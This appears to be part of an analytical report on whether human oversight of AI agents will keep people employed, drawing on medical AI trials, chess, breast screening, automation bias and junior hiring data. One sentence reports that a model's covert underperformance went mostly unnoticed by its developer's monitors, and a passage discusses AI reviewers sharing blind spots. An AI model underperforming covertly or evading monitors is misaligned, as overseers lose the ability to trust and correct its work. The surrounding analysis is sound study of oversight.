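GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, but GPT-5.4 needed about a third more human review because its stated confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five levels of confidence, and no threshold between them met the requirements, so every case went to a clinician. For these systems, stated confidence that more reliably identified wrong answers could have saved more human work than a small gain in accuracy.

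The amount of review also rises steeply with the target. At 85 per cent, every system had to send more than 90 per cent of cases to a person. This follows largely from how the researchers set up the test, so it is weaker evidence for human oversight than it may appear. They chose thresholds that put the success rate five percentage points above the target on the first set of cases. A target of 85 per cent therefore required 90 per cent, the success rate they had assumed for the clinicians. Since the systems' unreviewed answers were never that good, nearly every case had to go to review. With more accurate reviewers, the same target would have required fewer reviews.

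Even the lower figures imply much more oversight than robotaxis need. If reviewing a case takes as long as doing it from scratch, sending 30 per cent of cases to a person saves at most 70 per cent of the human work. The hospital would then need about 3.3 times as many audits to keep people working as many hours as before. Chatrath and colleagues didn't measure how long reviews take. They also studied only one kind of work, so these shares may not apply to other businesses.

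### When the overseer goes: lift operators and flight engineers

People sometimes stop overseeing a machine altogether. Lifts that passengers could work with buttons existed by the 1890s, but large buildings kept operators for decades to line the lift up with the floor, work the doors and reassure passengers. In September 1945, about 15,000 lift operators, doormen and other building workers in New York went on strike, and roughly 1.5 million people couldn't get to work. The strike showed landlords how much they depended on the operators. In 1950 the lift manufacturer Otis installed fully automatic lifts in an office tower in Dallas, and over the next two decades most operators lost their jobs.

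Automatic levelling and doors that wouldn't open between floors had taken over the lift operator's main duties. Emergency telephones and stop buttons helped persuade passengers that they would be safe alone. Bessen later looked at the roughly 270 occupations in the 1950 US census and found that lift operator was the only one that had disappeared mainly because of automation. This is mildly encouraging for workers in general, but the job that disappeared consisted largely of running and watching a single machine. Inspectors and repair crews still oversee lifts, but each covers many lifts and visits only occasionally.

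Airlines removed an overseer from the cockpit more gradually. From 1948, American rules required airliners weighing more than 80,000 pounds to carry a flight engineer, who sat behind the two pilots and monitored the engines, fuel and electrical systems. In 1965 regulators replaced the weight limit with a test of the crew's workload, which let smaller jets such as the Boeing 737 fly with two pilots. Pilots' unions still wanted a third person in the cockpit, so President Reagan appointed a task force in 1981. It concluded that two people could fly the new generation of airliners safely and that adding a third wouldn't make flights safer. The Boeing 767 entered service with two pilots the following year, and a two-pilot version of the 747 followed in 1989.

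By then, computers could monitor the aircraft's systems and alert the pilots when something needed attention. Years of flights on the smaller jets had also provided evidence that two-person crews were safe. Passenger numbers on American airlines roughly tripled between the early 1980s and 2019. This growth raised demand for pilots, since each flight still needed two, but not for flight engineers, because the new aircraft needed none.

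Whether an agent keeps its overseer may depend partly on whether it can stop safely when something goes wrong. A lift that detects a fault can usually stop and wait for help, whereas an aircraft has to keep flying until someone or something lands it. Robotaxis are more like lifts, and Aurora told Markey that its lorry can pull off the motorway safely if a remote assistant doesn't answer. Many office agents can stop even more easily, because delaying a report does little harm. Being able to stop doesn't help with errors the agent fails to notice, but it means a firm can leave the agent alone between checks.

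## When machines do the checking

Even an agent that can stop safely needs its work checked, and the need claim assumes that a human check improves the result. If the machine is more accurate than the person, the person's check can make the result worse. If a second machine can check the work just as well, the agent still needs an overseer, but the overseer doesn't have to be human.

### Chess teams

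Chess has an unusually long record of people working with machines that could beat them. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue computer defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov. A year later, Kasparov drew 3–3 with Veselin Topalov in a match in León, Spain, where each could consult a chess program. Eight online "freestyle" tournaments followed between 2005 and 2008. Entrants could use any program, book or adviser, and programs could also play alone.

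At first, people clearly added something to the computers' play. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that two amateurs with three computers won the first event, beating teams of strong grandmasters. The amateurs were rated 1685 and 1398, while grandmasters are usually rated at least 2500. According to ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth*, the pair also finished ahead of the world's strongest computers. People in such teams compared different programs' suggestions and ruled out moves not worth analysing, which is close to what supporters of the argument expect workers to do with agents.

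Two years later, the advantage was much smaller. Nickel (2007), in *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*, describes the sixth event, where a program running unaided on 32 processors came first in the main stage. About half of the 112 entrants let their programs play automatically, as did five of the ten finalists, so teams and programs did about equally well, though a human-led team won the final.

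The evidence on move quality is also mixed. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan used a later, stronger program to judge 850 freestyle performances and 849 by computers playing alone in the same years. If the two groups had been equally good, each would have taken about half of the top 100 places. When Regan ranked performances by how often they matched the later program's choice of move, freestyle entrants took 85 of those places. When he ranked them by average error size, freestyle entrants did slightly worse than the computers. Some freestyle entrants were programs playing alone, which makes the comparison less clear.

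The economist Tyler Cowen had used freestyle chess as a model for the future of work. In 2013, Business Insider's *Humans Are On The Verge Of Losing One Of Their Last Big Advantages* reported his view that human-computer teams had generally been better than computers alone in 2008 but were increasingly losing that edge. Nickel (2014), in *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014*, reports that a team led by Anson Williams still won a two-month event with 30 entrants. But in 2017 a program won a similar tournament by itself, and the best human-led entry came third.

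Wins have become rare in correspondence chess, in which players have days to consider a move and may use programs. Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, describes winning the 32nd world championship with two more wins than losses, and one of those wins came from a clerical error. Some strong tournaments now end without a single win. Edwards used to beat opponents by finding moves whose value lay too far ahead for programs to calculate, such as a rook move that led to a winning endgame when the programs' top choice would have let Black draw. Newer programs have made this much harder. In the next championship, which ended in 2025, ten players shared the title. Draws between people using the same software suggest that whatever the players add is rarely enough to win, though they don't prove that the players add nothing.

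In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a person paired with a chess AI can now hardly do better than defer to it. They attribute this to speed, because chess rewards long calculations done quickly and most work doesn't. Where speed does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow tools for the fast parts and people keep control of the whole. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to greatly outperform people at relatively few real tasks. They predict, for example, that it won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections, where chance limits how accurate anyone can be.

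Speed is probably only part of the explanation. Chess also has fixed rules, no hidden information and an undisputed result, so a program can improve by playing against itself. Most office work lacks these features, though writing software that must pass a set of tests comes fairly close.

People have drawn broader lessons from chess in both directions. Edwards expects accountants, doctors and lawyers to come under similar pressure within a decade. *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018) shares a prediction by the pseudonymous writer Gwern that in any useful combination of person and machine, the person will become a liability within ten years. A commenter objected that we can learn little about other work from games with full information and limited options. Gwern replied that, in that case, Cowen and Kasparov shouldn't have generalised from them either. That is a fair criticism of Cowen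 and Kasparov, but it gives no reason to expect the ten-year limit to hold in other work.

### When a second opinion helps

Suppose a machine is right with probability a. A reviewer turns a share c of its wrong answers into right ones, but also turns a share f of its right answers into wrong ones. Together they are right with probability

a × (1 − f) + (1 − a) × c

which is better than the machine alone only if

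c / f > a / (1 − a)

If the machine is right half of the time, a reviewer improves the results as long as they are more likely to correct a wrong answer than to spoil a right one. If it is right 95 per cent of the time, they have to be more than 19 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. At 99 per cent, a reviewer who corrects half of the machine's errors still makes the results worse overall if they spoil more than about one right answer in 200.

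A reviewer who is less accurate than the machine can still meet this condition, but only if the reviewer has information the machine lacks or at least makes different mistakes.

### Experiments on people with AI

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. Where people were better than the AI, the combination did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone, but where the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone.

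If that pattern holds, then as AI improves, some tasks that a person and a machine now do best together will be done best by the machine alone. But in most of the experiments, a person saw the AI's answer and then made the decision. Hardly any divided the work between person and machine in advance. Combinations also did relatively better at creating things, such as text, than at making decisions, though only about a tenth of the results concerned creation.

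An experiment by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues helps explain the losses. They varied whether radiologists saw an AI tool's predictions and whether they saw the patient's history. Autor and Manyika (2025), in *A Better Way to Think About AI*, quote the finding that the tool did better than two-thirds of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions didn't improve their performance on average. The radiologists often overrode the tool when it was confident, and followed it when it was unsure and their own judgement was better. In terms of the condition above, they changed too many right answers and corrected too few wrong ones. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can avoid such mistakes, a hospital should usually give a case to either a radiologist or the AI, not both.

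Autor and Manyika blame the tool's design. Its developers built it to read scans as a radiologist would, so it couldn't take account of the patient's history or discuss a disagreement. They expect AI designed for collaboration to do better, but two of the studies they cite didn't test that kind of collaboration. In one, published in *PNAS*, researchers combined diagnoses from five language models with those that physicians had already made without AI, across 2,133 medical cases. The combined diagnoses were more accurate than those of either physicians or models because the two made different kinds of errors. This is good evidence that human judgement can add accuracy, but no physician checked a machine's work. The other study, published in *Nature*, tested Google's medical system AMIE, which outscored primary-care doctors on 30 of 32 measures while working without a doctor.

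Two other studies did test doctors working with AI. McDuff and colleagues (2025), in *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, gave 20 clinicians 302 difficult published cases and asked them to list possible diagnoses. Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 physicians to work with or without GPT-4 and graded their reasoning as well as their answers.

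A study Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026 instead compared its system MAI-DxO with generalist physicians. The system and the physicians worked separately through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests. On the hardest cases, the physicians had reference materials.

| Study and measure | People without the AI | AI alone | People with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| McDuff and colleagues: right diagnosis among the top ten | 36.1% | 59.1% | 51.7% |
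| Goh and colleagues: median score | 74% | 92% | 76% |
| Microsoft: very hard cases | 36% | 83% | – |
| Microsoft: more typical emergency cases | 47% | 80% | – |

Clinicians in McDuff's study did much better with the AI, and physicians in Goh's barely improved, but neither group matched the AI working alone. Microsoft's figures don't show what a physician could add to its system. To improve on an AI that is right 83 per cent of the time, a physician would have to be about five times as likely to correct a wrong diagnosis as to overturn a right one.

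These results also count against Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation of chess, since diagnosis doesn't depend on fast calculation. But all the cases were written or simulated. A doctor who examines a real patient may notice things that aren't in the case notes, and that sort of information makes a second opinion useful.

### Breast screening

The MASAI trial tested a planned division of labour between AI and radiologists in breast screening. In Sweden, where it took place, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard procedure or to screening with AI. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read mammograms that scored 9 or less, and two read those that scored 10.

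Hernström and colleagues (2025) report that radiologists made 61,248 readings in the AI group, 44 per cent fewer than the 109,692 in the other group. They still found more cancers in the AI group, 338 compared with 262, with almost no increase in false alarms. Gommers and colleagues (2026) then followed the women for two years. Cancers diagnosed between screenings, including any the readers had missed, were no more common in the AI group, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76.

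Radiologists still read every mammogram, so the trial is consistent with the need claim. But clinics would have to screen 79 per cent more women to give radiologists as many readings as before, and screening programmes already invite most women in the eligible age groups. Demand for their other work may keep radiologists busy, as it has so far, but they have fewer mammogram readings to do.

MASAI didn't test the AI alone, so it can't show how much the remaining radiologist added. Another Swedish study, by Dembrower and colleagues (2023), gives some idea. The AI and two radiologists each read the mammograms of 55,581 women, and if any of the three flagged a mammogram, radiologists discussed whether to recall the woman.

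| Whose flags count | Cancers found |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 246 |
| Two radiologists | 250 |
| AI and one radiologist | 261 |
| AI and two radiologists | 269 |

Adding one radiologist to the AI found 15 more cancers, or one for every 3,700 mammograms read. Adding a second radiologist found eight more, or one for every 6,900. The first radiologist's reading may well be worth its cost because missing a cancer is so serious, but the case for the second is weaker. Detecting the AI's 246 cancers also required people, because radiologists discussed every mammogram it flagged.

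### AI reviewers and shared blind spots

AI can also check the work of other AI. For example, one agent writes a change to a program, and another looks for bugs, either before a person reviews the change or instead of a person. Narayanan and Kapoor count this as a form of control, and their examples include language models that judge whether a proposed action is safe and simple, reliable AI systems that oversee more capable ones. So the amount of control could grow, as they predict, while people do a shrinking share of it.

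Catalini and colleagues call AI-led verification an illusion. In their model, a firm can use human or AI checks, and AI checks get cheaper as computing power grows. More output then passes some kind of check, so the share that counts as verified can look reassuringly high. But if the AI checker tends to fail in the same situations as the system it checks, it will approve many of that system's errors.

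Suppose an agent makes 100 errors and an AI reviewer misses 20 of them. A second reviewer that is just as good, and whose misses are unrelated to the first one's, would leave only four. But suppose 15 of the errors come from a misunderstanding that the agent and all the AI reviewers share. Each reviewer still misses 20 errors, but adding more reviewers can't bring the number that remain below 15. The last row adds a person who doesn't share the misunderstanding and catches half of the errors the AI reviewers miss.

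| Reviewers | Errors left if misses are unrelated | Errors left if AI reviewers share 15 |
|---|---|---|
| One AI | 20 | 20 |
| Two AIs | 4 | 15.3 |
| Three AIs | 0.8 | 15.0 |
| One AI, then a person | 10 | 10 |

When an AI reviewer catches 80 per cent of errors and a person catches only half, a second AI reviewer is a better addition than the person if the reviewers' misses are unrelated. The person is more useful if the AIs tend to miss the same errors, which is probably the best argument for keeping a human reviewer who is less accurate than the machine.

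*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) measures how often AI systems share errors, which Catalini and colleagues don't do. It compares more than 350 models and finds that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Using a rival company's model as the reviewer is still sensible, but it may therefore help less than a firm hopes.

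AI reviewers can also be bad at the job. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) cites the developers of ChemCrow, a 2023 chemistry agent, who found that GPT-4 couldn't reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when it graded its own work. Models have improved a lot since then, but in November 2026 OpenAI reported that its monitors had mostly missed covert underperformance by one of its models.

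Different people also make some of the same mistakes. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, programmers separately wrote 27 versions of the same program. In a million tests, two or more versions failed on the same test much more often than they would have if their errors had been unrelated. A firm choosing between a human and an AI reviewer should therefore look at which errors each misses as well as how many. Unlike AI reviewers, human reviewers also get tired and stop paying attention.

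### Tests and proofs

A firm can avoid many shared errors by using a checker that doesn't rely on a language model's judgement. Ding and colleagues rank methods for checking AI research, with formal proofs at the top, followed by tests that a computer can run and physical experiments. Human judgement is in the bottom group, along with the opinions of AI models. Ding and colleagues cite FunSearch, in which a language model proposes programs and a separate evaluator runs and scores them. The evaluator rejects bad programs, so the model can propose any number of them without doing much harm. The system has produced new mathematical results this way.

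Formal proof gives the strongest guarantee. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the author writes a theorem and every step of its proof in a language that a computer can read. A small program then checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier results. An invalid step won't pass, however unreliable the author is. Nobody has to understand the argument, so a computer can check a million-line proof that no person would read.

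Catalini and colleagues accept that AI is safe to use where checking is this easy, giving mathematical proofs as an example. Narayanan and Kapoor note that engineers already use formal verification to prove that AI-written code meets its specification.

Someone still has to make sure the specification is right. Suppose a program is meant to sort a list of customers by name, and the specification requires only that the output be in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list would meet that requirement, so the specification also has to require that the output contain the same customers as the input. Reading those two requirements is essential oversight, but it may take a person only a few minutes, however long the program and its proof are.

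This kind of check also requires people to provide something a computer can check, and often they don't. Ding and colleagues examined 24 automated research systems, most of them built on language models. Developers had released the code for 83 per cent of the systems, but had released the records or settings needed to reproduce a run for only 38 per cent. Without those, a reviewer may have to rely on the system's own account of what it did.

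### What is left for people to check

Machines can take over a check when someone has defined a right answer and a computer can test for it. They can confirm that a proof is valid, that a program passes its tests or that an invoice matches an order. Catalini and colleagues add checks on how an agent did the work. If software keeps signed records that nobody can secretly alter, a computer can confirm which model the agent used, what data it drew on and who gave it permission.

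Machines can also take over checks that nobody can write rules for, as long as people eventually learn the right answers and can measure how often the machine was wrong. Breast screening meets this condition because missed cancers usually come to light within a few years. Reviews of a company's long-term strategy mostly don't, because the results take years to appear and have many causes. It is therefore hard to show that a machine judges strategy better than a person does, or that the person judges it well.

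Other checks depend on what somebody wants. Autor and Manyika use the example of remodelling a kitchen, for which there is no single best design. An AI might predict very accurately which design a family will like, but the family still decides whether they like it. This supports a version of the need claim that better AI doesn't threaten, but this kind of checking creates little employment, because the family spends an evening looking at designs and isn't paid for it.

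People may also remain involved because someone has to answer for the result. Catalini and colleagues expect doctors and engineers to be paid mainly for spot-checking work and staking their reputations on it, rather than for doing it. If their checks don't make the result more accurate, the job depends on laws or customers that require a human signature. Catalini and colleagues predict that people will pay extra for work labelled "human-approved", as they do for handmade goods, so reviewers would have jobs even if they never caught an error.

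## Human limits on oversight: attention, lost skill and fewer junior posts

Oversight makes agents more useful only if people can do it well. Automation may make people worse at overseeing agents, and it may also remove the junior posts where they would have learned to do it.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Engineers who consider operators unreliable automate everything they can. The operators are left to do the tasks nobody knew how to automate, watch the machine, and take over when it fails.

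Taking over from an automated system requires skill that fades without practice. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new output level with a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After years of watching a machine do the job, the experienced operator may have lost that skill. Yet people usually have to take over because something has gone wrong, which is when the job is hardest. They also need to know what the plant has been doing. People who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to find out, but someone who takes over suddenly doesn't have that time.

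People are also bad at monitoring. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. An alarm can take over the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice if it stops working. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

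Bainbridge also suggested that the most reliable systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get little practice on the job. Say an operator trains for 40 hours a year. That is 12 minutes of training per intervention if they step in 200 times a year, but 20 hours if they step in only twice. This training is oversight work that doesn't shrink as machines improve, which supports the claim that automation raises demand for oversight. But as training time per intervention rises, firms also have more reason to design systems that don't need the operator, as aircraft makers did with the flight engineer.

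Checking an agent's report is easier in one respect, because the reviewer can take time to work out what the agent did. The reviewer still needs enough skill to recognise a mistake, and enough attention to look for one after reading hundreds of reports that contained none.

### Automation bias and the rules that ignore it

Automation bias makes monitoring harder still. Someone who sees the machine's answer first may accept it despite evidence against it, or may not look for a problem because the machine didn't report one.

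*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80 per cent to between 20 and 45 per cent, and experience only partly protected them. In another experiment, recruiters with a good AI read CVs less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. People can also trust a machine too little, like the radiologists in Agarwal's experiment who overrode a tool when it was confident.

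If reviewers pay less attention as errors become rarer, the number of errors they find per output checked falls faster than the error rate. Suppose an agent's error rate drops from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, so 1,000 outputs contain 10 errors instead of 50. A reviewer who catches half the errors both before and after the drop finds 5 instead of 25. If the reviewer's attention slips and they catch only a quarter after the drop, they find two or three, about a tenth as many as before.

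Many lawmakers assume that people can overcome these problems. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviewed 41 documents on how people should oversee government algorithms. Of these, 23 were laws or bills, eight gave policy guidance, and ten concerned controversial risk scores in American criminal justice and child welfare. Some restrict fully automated decisions, while others require a person to make the final decision or carry out a "meaningful" review.

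Green found that policymakers rarely cited evidence that such oversight works, and that the vast majority of research suggested people couldn't reliably do what the policies required. The rules may do harm, because they let an agency adopt a faulty algorithm on the grounds that a person is in charge, then blame that person when the algorithm fails. Green would instead require agencies to justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that people can oversee it, and to get public approval before using it.

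Green's conclusion may not apply fully to AI agents, because a programmer can run an agent's code, while a judge can't test whether a defendant would have reoffended. The review still shows that a law can create many hours of checking without much protection. Green's alternative would also create human work, but that work, like outside audits of AI companies, wouldn't increase with the number of decisions.

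### Three studies of people checking an agent

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested how well people find an agent's mistakes. In each of three studies, 12 employees of a large technology company checked the work of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that uses a web browser.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could step in whenever they liked. Among the attempts they completed, one of nine pizza orders was wrong, as were five of ten searches for tuna recipes and ten of twelve calculations of a family's savings from annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the child price and estimated it. Only three of those participants noticed, and none of the three reached the right answer.

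The researchers then tried three ways of summarising what the agent had done. Participants saw a finished task and judged whether the answer was right.

| Summary | Wrong answers identified | Right answers identified | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Text with links to evidence | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| List of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

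Each summary came with different tasks, so the comparison is rough. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's steps had seemed reasonable, which may be why the flowchart did worst.

For the third study, the researchers linked the list of requirements and assumptions to the agent's full log. Participants who found an error took an average of 230 seconds with this design and 271 seconds with the ordinary log. Overall accuracy was 77 per cent with the new design and 73 per cent without it. Judging by these figures, participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either design, and the whole difference in accuracy came from two right answers they rejected with the ordinary log. When they missed an error, they were more confident with the new design (4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6).

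Half of the answers in the third study were wrong, and participants knew their task was to judge them. Office reviewers who see fewer errors and have other work to do may catch a smaller share of them. But they can spend longer than the researchers' suggested five minutes on an important answer, and they may know the subject better.

### How agents wear out their overseers

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, blame much of the problem on how companies design agents. A user has to pursue their own goal while supervising the agent, often by approving one request after another until they stop reading them. The agent produces plans, actions and explanations faster than anyone can review them. The user also gets less practice at the work itself, and Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents makes people worse at overseeing them.

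The paper also describes how poor oversight could make later agents harder to oversee. Developers often train models on people's approvals. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make errors even harder for the next users to spot. This risk is plausible, but the paper doesn't show that it has happened.

Mitchell and colleagues propose six groups of remedies. Developers can add friction, for example by having users record their own answer before they see the agent's. They can also ask for approval less often and group related actions, so that a person makes one considered decision instead of twenty quick ones. Employers can monitor how well reviewers check the agent's work, train them and have them regularly work without AI, schedule breaks and rotations, and choose reviewers who don't benefit from approving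 the output.

A firm can monitor reviewers by planting known errors and measuring how many they catch. It needs this catch rate to decide whether a check is worth its cost. If a reviewer catches 30 of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between 46 and 74 per cent. Bainbridge warned that artificially increasing a machine's failures would make operators distrust it, so a firm should probably tell reviewers that some of the errors are tests.

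Most of these remedies take time. If training, breaks and practice use a fifth of an overseer's paid hours, each hour of checking costs 25 per cent more, so a $200 check rises to $250. Each check then takes more paid human time, but fewer checks are worth buying.

Mitchell and colleagues disagree with people who think better explanations from agents would solve the problem. They argue that users rarely study explanations closely, and that an explanation can make them trust a wrong answer more. The tests of Magentic-UI support this, since the new design made people more confident about errors they had missed. Mitchell and colleagues also reject the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for people to judge, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions, and that agents are changing too fast for people to adapt.

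### How much skill people lose

Whether overseers lose their skills is less certain. Margondai and colleagues discuss a study of 19 experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies. After their clinics introduced AI, the doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 22.4 per cent of the colonoscopies they did without it, down from 28.4 per cent before. Critics noted that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection. The doctors also didn't find significantly fewer advanced growths, which is hard to explain if they had become less skilled.

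The evidence from aviation is better. Pilots who rely on automation mostly keep their manual skills but get worse at tracking the aircraft's situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. Bainbridge had expected manual skills to fade as well. The loss of diagnostic skill is more relevant to office work than the loss of manual skill, because overseers there mostly contribute judgement.

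Older tools don't always weaken people's skills. Two reviews, one of 79 classroom studies and one of 54, found that calculators improved students' mathematical skills. AI may be different because a calculator leaves the user to decide how to solve the problem, but Margondai and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis.

### Junior work as training

Even if today's experts keep their skills, someone will have to replace them. Catalini and colleagues argue that people become experts partly by doing routine work alongside experienced colleagues, who show them which details matter. Once agents do that work more cheaply, juniors lose the practice. Catalini and colleagues call this the Missing Junior Loop, and model it as

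growth in expertise = constant × study^γ × (work practice + σ × simulated practice)^(1 − γ) − expertise lost

γ (between 0 and 1) measures how much a field depends on theory, and σ measures how well simulated practice substitutes for real work. Suppose γ is 0.5, there is no simulated practice, and each junior's work practice falls from 100 hours to 25. The economy then gains new expertise at half the earlier rate. If it loses 5 per cent of its expertise each year and had previously been replacing all of that loss, its total expertise would eventually halve, but would still be at about 80 per cent of its original level after ten years. Firms could therefore cut junior posts for a long time before they had much trouble finding experts.

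An individual firm may also have little reason to prevent this. Say a junior costs $60,000 a year and does $60,000 worth of routine work, so the firm trains a future expert at no net cost. If an agent can do the same work for $10,000, employing the junior instead costs an extra $50,000 a year. The firm may never recover that money, because a rival can hire the junior once they are trained.

Catalini and colleagues think existing experts also help to replace themselves, which they call the Codifier's Curse. For example, when a lawyer corrects an agent's handling of an unusual clause, the developer gets an example to train on. Later agents then need less correction, so skilled oversight can reduce demand for overseers. A lawyer who refuses to make such corrections gains little if another will make them for a fee.

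How quickly this happens depends on how often new kinds of cases appear and how good the corrections are, neither of which Catalini and colleagues measure. The tired overseers Mitchell and colleagues describe would also slow the process, because an agent learns very little when people approve its work without reading it.

### Are firms hiring fewer juniors?

The most detailed evidence comes from the payroll company ADP, whose records cover millions of American workers. The August 2025 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13 per cent relative to less exposed ones. A November update put the decline at 16 per cent. Both figures adjust for shocks to individual firms.

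The August 2026 version, by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), uses a simpler measure. Between November 2022 and June 2026, young people's employment fell by about 11 per cent in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the others. This left it 19 per cent lower in the exposed occupations than if it had kept pace with the others, compared with 15 per cent lower in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The decline came mainly from reduced hiring rather than more departures, and it was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks.

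Some studies of individual firms also find a decline in junior hiring. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) cites research by Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum in which firms that adopted AI reduced early-career hiring by 22 per cent from 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a British study in which firms highly exposed to AI slowed their hiring, particularly for junior positions.

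Junior posts may also have declined for reasons other than AI. American interest rates rose sharply from March 2022, technology firms corrected for overhiring during the pandemic, and a tax change made companies spread their deductions for software development over several years. In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) find that unemployment risk in exposed occupations started rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, and then levelled off. After accounting for interest rates, they find no significant additional effect in the period after ChatGPT's release. Graduates from 2021 onwards also entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier graduates, a gap that opened before ChatGPT came out.

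This is a good reason not to date AI's effects from ChatGPT's release, but it doesn't explain all of the payroll results. Unemployment records leave out many first-time job seekers, who may not qualify for benefits, and the data on when graduates started work run only to December 2024. In the payroll data, the gap kept growing long after interest rates peaked. It also persists when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms and computer occupations, where overhiring and the tax change should have mattered most.

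Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. Employment of the youngest workers fell by 18 percentage points in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation cuts that to 9 points. Something other than AI may be hurting graduates, or AI may be replacing the kind of knowledge they learn at college. Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the decline.

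Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, find no significant rise in recent American graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, even when they include people who want a job but aren't looking for one. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) also finds no decline linked to AI exposure in industry payrolls through early 2026, and predicts that any effect will appear first in the hiring of new entrants. Neither result rules out a loss of junior posts. A graduate who waits tables instead of working as a paralegal counts as employed but doesn't learn to check contracts.

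It therefore seems likely that fewer young people are entering exposed occupations and that AI is part of the reason. Nobody has yet shown that this leads to fewer competent overseers. Those affected would still be early in their careers, so it may take years to find out.

### Training without junior posts

Simulated practice could replace some of the lost experience. If an hour of simulation teaches half as much as an hour of work, the juniors in the earlier example would need 150 hours of it to make up for the 75 they lost. Catalini and colleagues are more optimistic, and expect AI to create realistic practice suited to each learner and to train people much more efficiently than traditional education or whatever comes up at work. A trainee could see failures in a month that might otherwise take years to encounter.

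They offer no data on how well this works. Bainbridge had already pointed out that nobody can simulate a fault they don't know about, so practice for unfamiliar failures has to teach general strategies. This matters for agents because developers may fix the known faults, leaving overseers to deal with the unknown ones.

Beginners perform much better with AI, but this doesn't show that they have learned to do the work or check it alone. Margondai and colleagues cite gains of about 30 per cent or more among new customer support agents. In another experiment, consultants using AI were 19 percentage points less likely to be right than those without it on a task just beyond the AI's abilities, where an overseer would be most useful.

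AI might also help less expert people oversee it. Margondai and colleagues describe research in which two models debated a question in front of judges who lacked some of the relevant information. The debate raised the judges' accuracy from 60 to 88 per cent, but the gains were smaller or absent in other settings.

### What firms do when good overseers are scarce

When good overseers become scarce and charge more, some firms may switch to AI checks that catch fewer errors. Suppose an expert charges $200 for a check that prevents $300 in losses from errors, while an AI check costs $40 and prevents $120 in losses. The firm gains $100 from the expert and $80 from the AI, so it hires the expert. If the expert's fee rises to $230, the firm would gain only $70, so it switches to the AI and loses another $180 to errors the expert would have caught.

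A firm with ten times as much at stake would keep the expert until the fee passed $1,840. As overseers become scarcer, a few could therefore earn much more from high-stakes work while other firms stop hiring them. A loss of skill can also lead firms to stop hiring overseers, even if pay doesn't rise. If the expert in the first firm becomes slightly worse at finding errors, so that each check prevents only $270 in errors, the firm switches to the AI even at the old fee of $200.

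The payroll data don't yet show much of a pay premium for scarce expertise. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that employment has changed more than base pay. But where people mostly use AI to complement their work, employment of workers over 40 has grown somewhat faster, which fits rising demand for experience.

Higher pay would normally encourage more people to train, and some might pay for their own simulated practice if firms no longer offered junior posts. But becoming an expert can take a decade, and the higher pay will be available then only if machines still can't do the checks.

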